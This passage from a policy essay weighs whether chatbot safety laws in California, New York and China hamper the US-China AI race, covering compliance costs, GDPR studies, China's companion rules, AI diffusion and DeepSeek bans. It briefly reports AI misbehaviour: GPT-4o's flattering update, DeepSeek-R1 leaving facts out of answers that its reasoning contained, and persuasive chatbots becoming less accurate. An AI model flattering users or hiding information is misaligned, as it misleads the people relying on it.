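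Estimates for assessments and paperwork come from studies of other laws. A 2021 study for the European Commission on its planned AI Act estimated that setting up a quality-management system for high-risk AI would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Consultants for California's justice department estimated in 2019 that complying with the state's general privacy law would initially cost a company with more than 500 employees about $2 million, and one with fewer than 20 about $50,000. That is $10,000 per employee for a firm of five people and $400 per employee for a firm of 5,000.

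Neither estimate covers chatbots, and complying with chatbot laws could easily cost OpenAI ten times as much. If it cost a hundred times as much, with 200 people employed at $1 million each, OpenAI would spend $200 million a year on compliance. That is 0.24% of its spending and would delay research by less than a day. The share should shrink, because a frontier developer's spending on chips grows much faster than the number of people needed to run age checks.

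The time these laws take from certain researchers may matter more than the money companies spend on compliance. Most compliance staff could never have trained a frontier model, but the researchers who shape a model's manner in later training do work on frontier models. They are scarce, every new model needs them, and New York's ban on flattery gives them more work. If ten of them spent a month a year on versions for minors, a company would lose less than a year of one researcher's work. That is a real loss, but these researchers have to deal with flattery anyway, as OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o shows.

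Age checks would take a much larger share of revenue from a companion start-up than from OpenAI. At 40 cents each, checking Character.AI's 20 million monthly users would cost $8 million, or 16% of its expected $50 million in annual revenue. Checking all of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would cost OpenAI $480 million, or about 1% of its revenue. The shares differ because Character.AI earns about $2.50 a year per user and OpenAI about $42. Actual costs would be lower for both companies, since the state laws cover only a fraction of their users and California's device signal is much cheaper than a commercial check. The burden would still be heavier for Character.AI, and if a law drives a companion company out of business, the cost will probably be the reason.

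### Companies help to write the rules

KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that OpenAI and other technology companies lobbied against an earlier California bill on children's chatbots. Newsom vetoed that bill because he thought it might amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. In January 2026, OpenAI and the bill's sponsor, the advocacy group Common Sense Media, jointly proposed a ballot measure. They halted the measure after child-safety groups criticised it, and in August OpenAI endorsed SB 1119.

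By then legislators had made the bill less demanding for companies. After July, they changed the yearly audits to audits every two years and removed punitive damages. They also deleted duties towards minors that duplicated SB 243, after TechNet pointed out that the overlap would leave companies with two sets of rules for the same reminders. Late amendments also reduced the situations in which families can sue, according to a Politico report cited by Gizmodo. It is unclear whether OpenAI influenced those amendments. The Senate passed the bill 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to Senator Padilla's office.

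OpenAI depends heavily on consumers, so its support for SB 1119 is decent evidence that it does not expect the bill to cripple its research. Supporting the bill also makes business sense, for the same reason as in the two-company game. The lawyer Kandi Parsons, quoted in *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children’s Online Safety Bills Into Law* (Parsons, 2026), explains that safety controls cost money and that companies generally prefer every competitor to operate under the same requirements.

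Other companies have tried to shape the rules at an earlier stage. In *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, McQue (2026) reports for NPR that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. Such an exemption would save a company money and leave some teenagers unprotected, whatever its effect on national strength. It would also undercut the claim that state chatbot laws burden frontier developers, because those developers are the companies best able to get one.

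### What Europe's privacy law did

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides the best evidence that regulating digital products can do economic damage. It has governed how organisations collect and use personal data since May 2018 and, like the chatbot laws, covers foreign companies that serve local users.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Nobody can predict which new apps will succeed, so losing thousands of obscure ones can mean losing a few that would have become popular. The researchers estimate that, in the long run, consumers lose about a third of the value they get from apps.

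*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, 2018) compared investment in European and American technology start-ups before and after the law took effect. The number of venture deals in Europe fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average deal shrank by 39.6%. The law treats foreign companies equally, but it evidently still hurt European start-ups more, presumably because more of their customers were in Europe.

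These large effects are evidence against the claim that rules on digital products cost nothing, and they make it quite plausible that chatbot laws will reduce the number of new companion apps. They are weaker evidence about frontier models, which come from a handful of companies with billions of dollars. A 17.6% fall in deals would matter to OpenAI, whose investors cover about half its costs. But the study covers only the first few months of the GDPR, when nobody knew how regulators would enforce it. The GDPR also applied to almost everything that a young internet company did with data, whereas SB 1119's main restrictions apply to minors.

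*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), by Mert Demirer and colleagues, comes closer to frontier work because it measures computing, using seven years of records from a large cloud provider. After the GDPR, European companies stored 26% less data than comparable American ones and did 15% less processing. Processing fell because the law raised the cost of data about all customers by about 20% on average, and companies with less data needed less computing to analyse it. A similar drop at a frontier developer would be alarming, but a chatbot law that restricts only minors' data gives OpenAI no reason to train a smaller model.

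The GDPR also strengthened big companies. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, studied the outside firms that websites use for advertising, analytics and similar services. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these firms for European visitors and were more likely to drop the small ones. Concentration in that market rose by 17%. If chatbot laws do the same, they will hurt competition and perhaps leave the companies that train frontier models slightly richer.

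### Rules that prompt invention

Regulation can also lead companies to innovate. Michael Porter, a business scholar at Harvard, argued in the 1990s that well-designed environmental rules push companies into innovations they would otherwise have missed, and that these can even cover the cost of compliance. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer tested the idea on American manufacturing in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997). When an industry's spending on pollution control rose by 10%, its research spending later rose by about 1.5%. But they found little evidence of more patents, so the extra research may have gone into complying with the rules.

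Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre found a clearer effect in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (2016). They compared companies in the European Union's carbon market, which makes large polluters pay for their emissions, with similar companies outside it. The market increased low-carbon patenting among the regulated companies by as much as 10%, and their other patenting did not fall.

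These studies give only limited support to opponents of the race argument. The carbon market led to inventions that cut carbon. By analogy, chatbot laws should lead to better age estimation, detection of suicidal users and control over flattery. Control over flattery could improve models for everyone, but there is no reason to expect rules about minors to make models better at hacking or mathematics.

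Whether a rule leads to useful inventions depends on how legislators write it. The carbon market charges companies for pollution and lets them choose how to reduce it, so a company profits from finding a cheaper way. California's duty to take "reasonable measures" gives chatbot companies some of the same freedom. New York's ban on using what a teenager said on a previous day gives them no such choice, so they have no reason to develop a safer kind of memory for teenagers there.

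## What China promotes and what it restricts

Since 15 July 2026, companies in China may not offer minors a virtual boyfriend or girlfriend, or encourage users of any age to become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. These rules conflict with the usual assumption behind the race argument, that China will press ahead while Americans restrict themselves. But governments restrict products for many reasons, and the rules are easier to interpret alongside what the Chinese government pays for.

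### What the plans pay for

The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, set out the AI+ Initiative in August 2025 to expand the use of AI across six fields, starting with science and industry. The initiative's main target is a "penetration rate" for smart devices and AI agents of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written for the German research institute MERICS, Arcesati treats these numbers as signals of where officials and companies should direct their efforts, while ministries and provinces write the detailed plans.

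The current five-year plan covers hardware in more detail. According to EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government will build national clusters of data centres, study the case for "ultra-large-scale" ones, and try to lower the price of compute for small companies. It also wants better domestic chips, AI that controls robots, and some exploration of "pathways towards general AI". A separate manufacturing plan, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls for factories to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models.

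A lot of money is going in the same direction. Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report that chip companies may get up to 500 billion yuan (about €60 billion) in additional subsidies. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a Stanford University collection of experts' comments on the five-year plan, Paul Triolo observes that large banks are lending much more to technology companies, with some aiming for growth of about 30%. In the same collection, Kendra Schaefer explains that export controls have pushed planners to get more out of the chips they already have. Too many of these chips sit in small, scattered data centres that use them inefficiently.

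The five-year plan also shows that the government takes the AI race with the United States seriously, even though it has restricted companion chatbots. Martin Chorzempa, another contributor to the forum, counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one, and notes that it refers to "fierce international competition".

But both plans promote companion chatbots. The State Council wants faster development of "companionship" apps, more "emotional consumption", and AI that comforts people and helps care for the elderly. The five-year plan also calls for companion apps. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) point out in a Chinese law journal that a national AI plan already called for assistants capable of emotional interaction in 2017.

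Chinese planners see value in companion apps as consumer products. They list them under consumption, beside AI phones and home robots, and the five-year plan elsewhere describes low consumer spending as a problem. A product that people enjoy paying for helps raise spending even if it does nothing for frontier capability. General assistants such as ByteDance's Doubao have a stronger claim to strategic value, because people who use them for work and study contribute to diffusion.

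### The fight for Chinese users

Chinese companies have ordinary commercial reasons to build chatbots. During the Lunar New Year holiday in February 2026, Alibaba spent 3 billion yuan (about $437 million) promoting its Qwen chatbot, partly by subsidising bubble tea that people ordered through it. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, gave away 1 billion yuan in coupons to promote its chatbot, Yuanbao, according to Reuters' *ByteDance's Doubao Won China's Holiday AI Chatbot Battle with 100 Million DAU*. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, promoted its chatbot, Doubao, during state television's holiday gala.

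Estimates of what this achieved vary widely. The research firm QuestMobile, cited by Ruwitch (2026) for NPR, counted 73.5 million people using Qwen on 7 February. In the survey that Reuters used, Qwen peaked at 30 million users, and not until Lunar New Year's Eve. Daily use fell after the holiday. One delivery driver told Ruwitch that he had got his free milk tea from Qwen and then gone back to Doubao.

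This is another example of the commercial race, with three Chinese companies competing for the same customers. ByteDance is also under pressure to make its chatbot, Doubao, profitable. A Doubao employee says in a story carried by Space Daily that the app's "real challenge" begins only after it has passed 100 million daily users.

A chatbot can win consumers without the most celebrated model. DeepSeek had R1, but Chow reports in *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China’s most popular AI app* that by August 2025 its chatbot was losing users while Doubao was gaining them. In its plans, the government calls for new kinds of consumer app, but the passages on consumption set no target for the number of chatbot users.

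### The companion rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for companion chatbots on 27 December 2025. It and four other government bodies issued the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services, on 10 April 2026. Two of the four, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, are responsible for much of China's industrial policy, so the rules had the formal backing of economic planners as well as the internet regulator.

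The measures apply to services that imitate a human personality, way of thinking and style of speech to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exempt customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, unless these involve such interaction. A maths-tutoring chatbot that became a pupil's confidant would presumably lose its exemption. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) say in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary by the law firm Han Kun, that the exemption avoids treating the whole industry alike.

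The measures forbid companies from indulging users to the point that users become addicted and their real relationships suffer. Companies also may not make replacing human contact an aim of their service. They must send every user a reminder after each two hours of continuous use, and must also prominently notify anyone who shows signs of dependence that the replies come from a machine. When a user asks to leave, the chatbot must end the conversation without trying to delay them.

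In China, a chatbot must try to calm a user in extreme distress and encourage them to seek help. If the user's life is in danger or they face a serious financial loss, the company must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual relatives. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other companion service. Companies must identify minors and switch them to a special mode that lets parents receive safety alerts, block particular characters and limit spending.

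Companies must also assess a service's safety before they launch it, after any major technical change, and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. They send the results to provincial regulators, and app stores must check that they have done so. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000. That is a very small sum for a company like ByteDance, but regulators can also order a company to stop offering the service.

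The article of the measures that forbids encouraging suicide also forbids content that incites subversion, violates socialist core values or promotes "historical nihilism", the official term for unwelcome accounts of the Communist Party's past. But the government encourages companion services for childcare, the elderly and people with special needs. *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) says the government also supports work on algorithms and chips.

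### Users outside China

The measures appear to exempt products for overseas users. They cover services offered to the public within China, and Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* concluded from similar wording in the draft that foreign-facing products fall outside them, though the final text doesn't explicitly say so. If that reading is right, MiniMax must follow the rules for Xingye, its companion app in China, but not for Talkie, the one American teenagers use.

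California's law, like China's rules, protects only people within its borders, so that limit isn't necessarily proof that China protects its own children while selling companions to children elsewhere. California's law already applies to Talkie.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

The regulator invited comments on its draft and then changed it considerably:

| | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
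|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Human-like services with emotional interaction | Only those with continuing emotional interaction; work, education and research tools exempt |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for all user conversations | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| A user who plans suicide | A human takes over the conversation | The company intervenes and alerts a guardian or emergency contact |
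| Minors | Companions allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; parental consent for other services under 14 |
| Elderly users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and risk warnings |
| Fines | None specified | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The change on training data bears most directly on the race argument. Chinese companies generally train on users' conversations unless the user opts out. Under the draft, they would have needed each user's separate consent. Geopolitechs warned that this would make the data "almost impossible to obtain" and could slow the improvement of models. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, called the requirement a major blow to competitiveness and predicted in February that the regulator would soften or remove it.

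The final rule softened the consent requirement by limiting separate consent to sensitive personal information, a category that in Chinese law includes health records and anything about a child under 14. Companion conversations are full of such details, unlike most requests to fix a spreadsheet. 段 and colleagues still expect some companies to have to change their opt-out systems.

The regulator softened the final rules overall but strengthened child protection, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), from AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI. Officials loosened the data provision that threatened to slow model development, and replaced a parental consent requirement for children's AI companions with a ban on the most intimate kinds. They published no explanation, and companies may have complained about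 the data provision only because it was expensive. Still, the changes are what one would expect if officials regard training data as a national asset and virtual partners for teenagers as dispensable.

### What the companies switched off

On 4 July, ByteDance and Alibaba told users that Doubao and Qwen would drop user-designed chat characters, according to Caixin's *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026). The companies called these personas agents, but they are unrelated to the AI agents that carry out office work. Tencent had already removed the equivalent feature from Yuanbao on 30 June.

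Alibaba disabled Qwen's characters on 10 July and its other user-facing agent services on 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone*. ByteDance switched off Doubao's characters on 15 July but let people read their old conversations until 15 October. After that, the data was to become unrecoverable, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Doubao and Alibaba’s Qwen to shut down AI agent features* (2026). The measures require companies to let users copy their chats, but not to let them move a character to another app.

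Many users were distraught. *'I still miss him'*, an Associated Press report (Fu, 2026), describes a 24-year-old woman who cried for days after losing an AI boyfriend she had exchanged about 700,000 words with. The government still allows adults to have virtual partners and had not banned this one. ByteDance directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, and MiniMax's Xingye also stayed open.

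The companies blamed uncertainty about the rules. Lv (2026), in *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*, reports that regulators had not published detailed standards, so developers could not tell how to comply. Analysts expected other companies to move risky companions out of their main apps too. Some users reasonably asked why the companies hadn't checked people's ages instead. Legislators elsewhere can learn from this, since a vague rule led large companies to remove features that adults were still allowed to use.

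Companions seem to have been a small part of the business. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in May, compared with about 3.9 million for Maoxiang in June. A Maoxiang subscription costs 25 yuan a month, so even if every user paid, the app would bring in about 1.2 billion yuan a year, well under half of what Alibaba spent on its holiday promotion. Users had built more than 8 million characters inside Doubao by 2024, but nobody outside ByteDance knows how many people had companions there.

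### Chinese and American duties compared

Taken together, the Chinese rules are not clearly stricter or milder than the new American ones:

| Duty | China | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Romance with minors | Virtual partners banned | California requires reasonable measures against it; New York bans such features |
| Time | Reminder every two hours for everyone; parents can use time limits | California limits minors to one hour at a time and two a day, unless a parent changes this |
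| Flattery and dependence | Limits for users of all ages | Limits for minors |
| Memory | No limit; users can delete chats | California switches it off by default for most minors; New York restricts it after 12 hours |
| Suicide risk | Intervene and alert a guardian or emergency contact | California requires referral to a crisis line |
| Training data | Separate consent for sensitive information | California restricts the use of minors' data; New York courts can order models destroyed |
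| Safety checks | Company assesses itself and reports to the regulator | California requires self-assessment, with outside audits from 2029 |
| Penalties | Up to about $30,000, or closure of the service | Up to $15,000 per child in California and $25,000 per violation in New York |
| Political content | Extensive bans | None |

China's rules are tougher on services for adults, while American rules are mostly tougher on services for teenagers. In *What to Know About China’s First AI Companion Rules*, Feng (2026) sees this contrast as evidence of a gap in American regulation. Companies in China also have less privacy from the state, because they must report to officials who can close them down. But American companies could face larger fines. In California, the penalty for intentional violations affecting two children could be as high as the largest Chinese fine.

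Singer and Sheehan, who compared the Chinese draft with California's milder 2025 law, suspect that some similarities are deliberate, because Chinese policymakers follow American regulation closely. They found that the two differ mainly in enforcement. California relies heavily on lawsuits by families, while China relies on officials and detailed technical standards. A company that operates in both countries needs two compliance systems, but it would struggle to show that the American requirements put it at a disadvantage against Chinese competitors in China.

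### Why China might restrict companions

A government normally restricts a product because it expects the restriction to do more good than harm. If Chinese officials only wanted to protect children, they must think that romantic chatbots for minors add little to national strength. If they also expected more births or tighter political control, they might have knowingly accepted some damage to Chinese AI in return. How much can be inferred from the rules about the strategic value of companion chatbots therefore depends partly on the officials' motives.

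China's measures don't mention births, and their ban on virtual partners applies only to minors. The government has also left Maoxiang and Xingye open, which it probably wouldn't have done if it wanted adults to give up their AI boyfriends and have children. Many Chinese people still suspect that the rules are motivated by worry about births. A 22-year-old designer told Fu that officials ban any app that keeps women too absorbed to have children. *China cracks down on chatbot romances as birthrate crisis worsens* (Compton, 2026) also links the rules to the shrinking population. The suspicion is understandable, since the five-year plan has a chapter on building a "birth-friendly society".

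Officials give psychological reasons for the restrictions. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, cites a survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they wanted to talk only to AI. Experts Fu interviewed think suicides in the United States, including those that led to the lawsuits against American companies, worried Chinese regulators. That would fit China's long history of restricting children's video games and internet use.

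Political control probably explains some of the wording, since a government that censors public speech has an obvious reason to worry about a chatbot that talks privately to millions of people. But China's 2023 rules on generative AI already required chatbots to uphold socialist core values, so the government didn't need a special rule on companions for that. It didn't need one for pornography either. MiniMax withdrew an earlier companion app, Glow, from app stores in 2023 over sexual content, and in 2025 Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the makers of another, Zhumengdao, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026).

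Enforcement may be selective. Fines are low and standards are unfinished, so much depends on which companies officials pursue, and they could be lenient with one whose models they value. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told Fu she doubted the rules would substantially derail companion services. If she is right, China has given up less than the July closures suggested.

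The rules could also be a mistake. Zhang acknowledges in the DigiChina forum that China's earlier crackdown on technology companies scared investors and entrepreneurs. The Chinese government could hurt its own industry again, so an American legislator should not copy a policy just because Beijing adopted it.

Zhang argues that when China decides an industry is strategic, it can change laws quickly to make room for it, as with driverless cars. Robotaxis run in more than 20 Chinese cities, while American authorities had allowed commercial services in only six. By contrast, Chinese officials put new restrictions on romance and dependence in companion chatbots, though they kept some encouragement for elderly care and childcare. This gives little support to the view that companion features matter to the geopolitical race, whatever the motives for the rules.

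Chinese officials also make an argument familiar to American social conservatives. Chen Liang, a law dean in Chongqing quoted by Xinhua, expects the rules to push companies away from maximising engagement and towards "socially valuable applications". Littlejohn and Hiner made much the same case for the GUARD Act. State media had good reason to quote a supporter of the policy, and Chen gives no evidence that researchers or chips have moved to such applications. But his argument shows that people on both sides of the race can see limits on companion chatbots as compatible with winning it.

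China restricts its own chatbots, so the version of the race argument that says it never would is false. A more careful version, which could still be right, says that China may have misjudged the drawbacks of these restrictions or may be better able to bear them than the United States is.

### Chinese models since July

There is no sign so far that removing companion features from some of China's biggest chatbots has slowed Chinese models, as it might have if those features were important to frontier work. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro 16 weeks after the rules took effect, and by Raschka's measure it was closer to the best American models at its release than Kimi K3 had been at its own. People who think China is falling further behind blame other things, such as export controls.

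This is a weak test. Five months is a short time to see an effect, and developers had probably collected much of the data for the autumn's models before July. Moonshot was not among the large companies that closed their companion features. MiniMax would be a better company to watch, because it both trains large models and sells companions. Even at MiniMax, a delay of a few days couldn't be distinguished from the normal variation between releases. The record so far can therefore rule out only a large and rapid effect.

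Chinese companies have lived with AI regulation for much longer than five months. Singer and Sheehan think they face "perhaps the highest compliance burden" of any AI companies in the world, yet they caught up quickly. Being behind may have made the burden easier to bear, because a company that can study its rivals' published methods and train on their models' answers can lose some time to paperwork and still close the gap. The leader has nobody to copy, so American developers could lose more from an equally heavy burden. However, most of China's burden comes from rules on what models may say and how companies register them, and no American chatbot law resembles those rules.

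## Use of AI abroad, data collection and influence

A popular chatbot could make a country stronger even if it didn't help build the next frontier model. People might get more done with it, and foreign companies might come to depend on the technology behind it. Its maker would also learn a lot about its users and could influence what they believe. This is the strongest argument that consumer chatbots matter strategically in themselves, and showing that a rule delays researchers by only a few days doesn't rebut it.

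### Why use can matter more than invention

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that national power depends more on spreading a technology through an economy than on inventing it. His theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which change work in many industries. They raise productivity only after ordinary businesses have bought equipment, trained people and reorganised their work. The country that does this most widely grows fastest, and over the long run that growth supports military and political power. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, Ding calls this contest a "diffusion marathon" and complains that American security officials are preparing for a sprint to AGI.

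British iron is one of Ding's cases. In the late 1700s Britain developed Cort's puddling process, which made wrought iron cheap. Ding told Stanford HAI, a university research institute, that iron goods were not a large share of British exports and earned no great monopoly profits. This counts against the idea that a country grows rich quickly by being first in an important industry. The process mainly affected growth from about 1815, once machine makers could cut metal precisely and other industries had begun to use iron machinery. Between 1870 and 1914 American industry gained enormously by building on machine tools that Britain had done much to invent, using them to make products from standard, interchangeable parts.

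Electrification was also slow to raise productivity. In a *South China Morning Post* interview reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding says that the American gains came only four decades after the first dynamo, because engineers first had to develop other inventions such as steam turbines.

A few industrial revolutions are a small sample, and AI may spread faster than electricity did, since a bakery can start using a chatbot without rewiring the building. Ding (2023) also told the Senate Intelligence Committee that his testimony was mainly about economic growth and had "less bearing" on other ways AI could affect national security. Someone can therefore accept his historical argument and still fear a sudden Chinese lead in cyberweapons.

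### Chat at home and AI at work

Ding cares most about whether small and medium-sized businesses in places like Iowa, or Qinghai in inland China, can use what the leading companies invent. That includes an accountant in Des Moines who uses AI to close the month's books in two days instead of four, but not a teenager who spends the evening talking to a virtual boyfriend.

Much consumer use lies between these two. A plumber with three employees has no software department, so the business may get AI through the ChatGPT account on the plumber's phone. Culbreth (2026), a student fellow at Georgetown University, argues in the essay *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* that American policy should pay more attention to consumers. That seems right for general assistants, and it is a reason to object to rules that make them hard for adults to use.

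Italy's block on ChatGPT gives some evidence of how much such a rule could disrupt work. The country's privacy regulator imposed it on 31 March 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compared the work that programmers in Italy and other European countries published on GitHub. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered within days. Italians also made more use of tools to bypass the block. A consumer chatbot had evidently become part of some people's work within four months of its launch.

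The number of people who use chatbots is a poor measure of diffusion. A column in ThePrint asks whether rapid growth in China reflects "an economic revolution or simply a chatbot craze", and suggests that people may be turning to AI assistants because China lacks good search engines. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* similarly argues that wide access to AI in America will not necessarily lead to useful applications. China's domestic targets for AI use count devices and agents, so meeting them wouldn't prove that factories had become more productive.

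### Selling American AI abroad

American policy treats foreign use of AI as part of the geopolitical race. The administration's AI Action Plan, quoted in Lawfare, predicts that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI" standards. An ecosystem here means chips, models, software and trained people working together. A country that has built its hospitals' systems around one supplier's products will find it expensive to switch.

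In July 2025 Trump signed an order to promote exports of this whole collection of products, which officials call the stack. The White House's *Executive Order 14320* (2025) gives one aim as reducing "international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". Under the programme, groups of companies offer packages with five layers:

1. chips, data centres and cloud services
2. systems for preparing and labelling data
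3. AI models
4. security
5. applications for particular kinds of work.

Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), at least 51% of the value of the hardware in an export package should normally be American, and no package may include an open-weight model from a Chinese developer. The call's examples of applications are software engineering, education, healthcare, agriculture, finance, law, defence, government administration and transport. Consumer chatbots are not among them, though the list is open-ended and a tutoring chatbot could count as education.

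Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November the Commerce Department chose 33 for what is now called the American SI Exports Program (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one, in which Salesforce offers its cloud, its data-management software and AI agents that run on its own and other companies' models. American diplomats will present the packages to foreign buyers, who can also expect quicker reviews of export licences and help finding federal finance. Since 30 November companies have also been able to apply for help with single deals.

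The programme may have little effect. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* against using it to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. But its design indicates which products officials most want foreigners to adopt, and a rule about teenagers and romantic personas affects none of the five layers.

### Free Chinese models

Washington's main worry about exports is that cheap Chinese open-weight models will become the world's default. A start-up in Nairobi might download Alibaba's Qwen because it is free. Its engineers would learn how Qwen behaves, adapt it to Swahili and write software around it, so when Alibaba released a better version, that would be the easiest one to adopt. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a US congressional commission on China, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements,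 which lead to more adoption. Developers had already published more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen.

*The ATOM Report* (2026) finds that the Chinese share of new models derived from open ones rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, while Europe's fell to 4%. On OpenRouter, a service where developers rent models from many companies, Chinese models' share of the text processed by open models rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) finds that Chinese families made up 60.5% of the open-weight use in scientific papers that relied on a single model family. OpenAI's open-weight model appeared in 0.7% of papers.

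These figures exclude closed models, which many customers still prefer, and sort models by country of origin, not by where people use them. Chatbot apps show almost the opposite pattern. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, and OpenAI doesn't offer it in China. Even if every American used it weekly, more than 850 million of its users would live outside the United States. Doubao's 382 million monthly users are presumably almost all Chinese. In January 2026 Microsoft, which sells competing products, estimated that DeepSeek's chatbot was strongest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, and that Africans used it two to four times as much as people in other regions. American companies don't offer their chatbots in several of those countries, so they have no users there to lose because of a product rule.

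American companies are behind in open models mainly because the leading companies keep their best models closed and charge for them. The engineers in Nairobi are choosing on price, quality and the freedom to modify the model, so California's time limits for children don't affect their choice.

Ding's theory also makes the spread of Chinese models look less alarming. If use matters more than invention, a free Chinese model benefits whoever uses it, just as British machine tools benefited American factories. CSIS notes that a growing number of American companies rely on Chinese open-weight models, so some AI use in the United States already depends on Chinese inventions. People who want to stop this need another reason, such as dependence on a supplier that might later withdraw its best models, or a fear that the models are unsafe or biased.

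### Why governments restricted DeepSeek's app

The core of the security case is that an app sends its users' data to the company that runs it. Under its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores the data it collects, including users' questions and uploaded files, on servers in China, GZERO Media reports. Chinese law obliges companies to assist state intelligence work. A chatbot can collect more than most apps because people tell it about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and paste in documents from work.

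Italy acted eight days after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and others soon followed. The main measures, drawn from Fortune, Malay Mail (2025) and Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026), were these:

| Place | Measure | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Nationwide block | Handling of users' data |
| Taiwan | Ban in government departments | Security |
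| Australia | Ban on government devices | National security |
| South Korea | Block on government devices | Collection of users' data |
| Germany | Request that Apple and Google remove the app | Safety of users' data |
| Czech Republic | Ban in public administration | Data security |
| India | Finance ministry told staff to avoid DeepSeek and ChatGPT | Confidentiality of documents |

New York, North Carolina, Texas and Virginia also banned DeepSeek on state devices. In South Korea the app disappeared from Apple's store in February while regulators investigated, though people who already had it could keep using it, according to Fortune. Downloads resumed in April. China's foreign ministry urged South Korea not to "politicize" the matter.

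Bans on official devices protect government secrets but don't cover ordinary users. Italy and Germany tried to protect everyone, but through privacy law, which they also apply to American companies. The News International's *What's going on with DeepSeek bans* mentions the Italian regulator's earlier block on ChatGPT. The regulator objected, among other things, that OpenAI didn't check users' ages. ChatGPT returned to Italy after four weeks, once OpenAI had added an age question and new privacy controls. Two months before it blocked ChatGPT, the same regulator had blocked Replika, an American companion chatbot, partly because of the risk to minors. Both American companies lost access to a foreign market, at least for a while, because they had too few safeguards.

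An open-weight model running on a user's own computers does not send data to its developer. A hospital in Kenya that runs DeepSeek's model this way sends nothing to the company's headquarters in Hangzhou. Governments that treat DeepSeek's app and its open-weight model as the same danger are confusing two different risks.

### Political slant

A model can reflect its developer's politics in any country where it is used. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high on the same questions in Simplified Chinese (used in mainland China), Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan) and English. R1 gave more answers that echoed Chinese state propaganda or were hostile to the United States. These answers were most common in Simplified Chinese and nearly absent in English, so an American who tests DeepSeek in English may miss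 most of the bias.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's answers with the reasoning it writes out beforehand. On politically sensitive questions, the reasoning often included facts, for example about government accountability, that the answer left out. CAISI reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. CAISI is an American government body and so not a neutral party, but its result agrees with the academic ones.

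Users of an open-weight model can retrain it to remove some of the slant, an option that users of DeepSeek's own app don't have. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on topics the Chinese government censors.

Chatbots can change people's minds, which makes slanted answers matter more. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with chatbots. Short conversations shifted opinions, and the methods that made a chatbot more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. But these chatbots were set up to persuade, whereas DeepSeek mostly omits information, and nobody has shown that its app has changed public opinion in any country.

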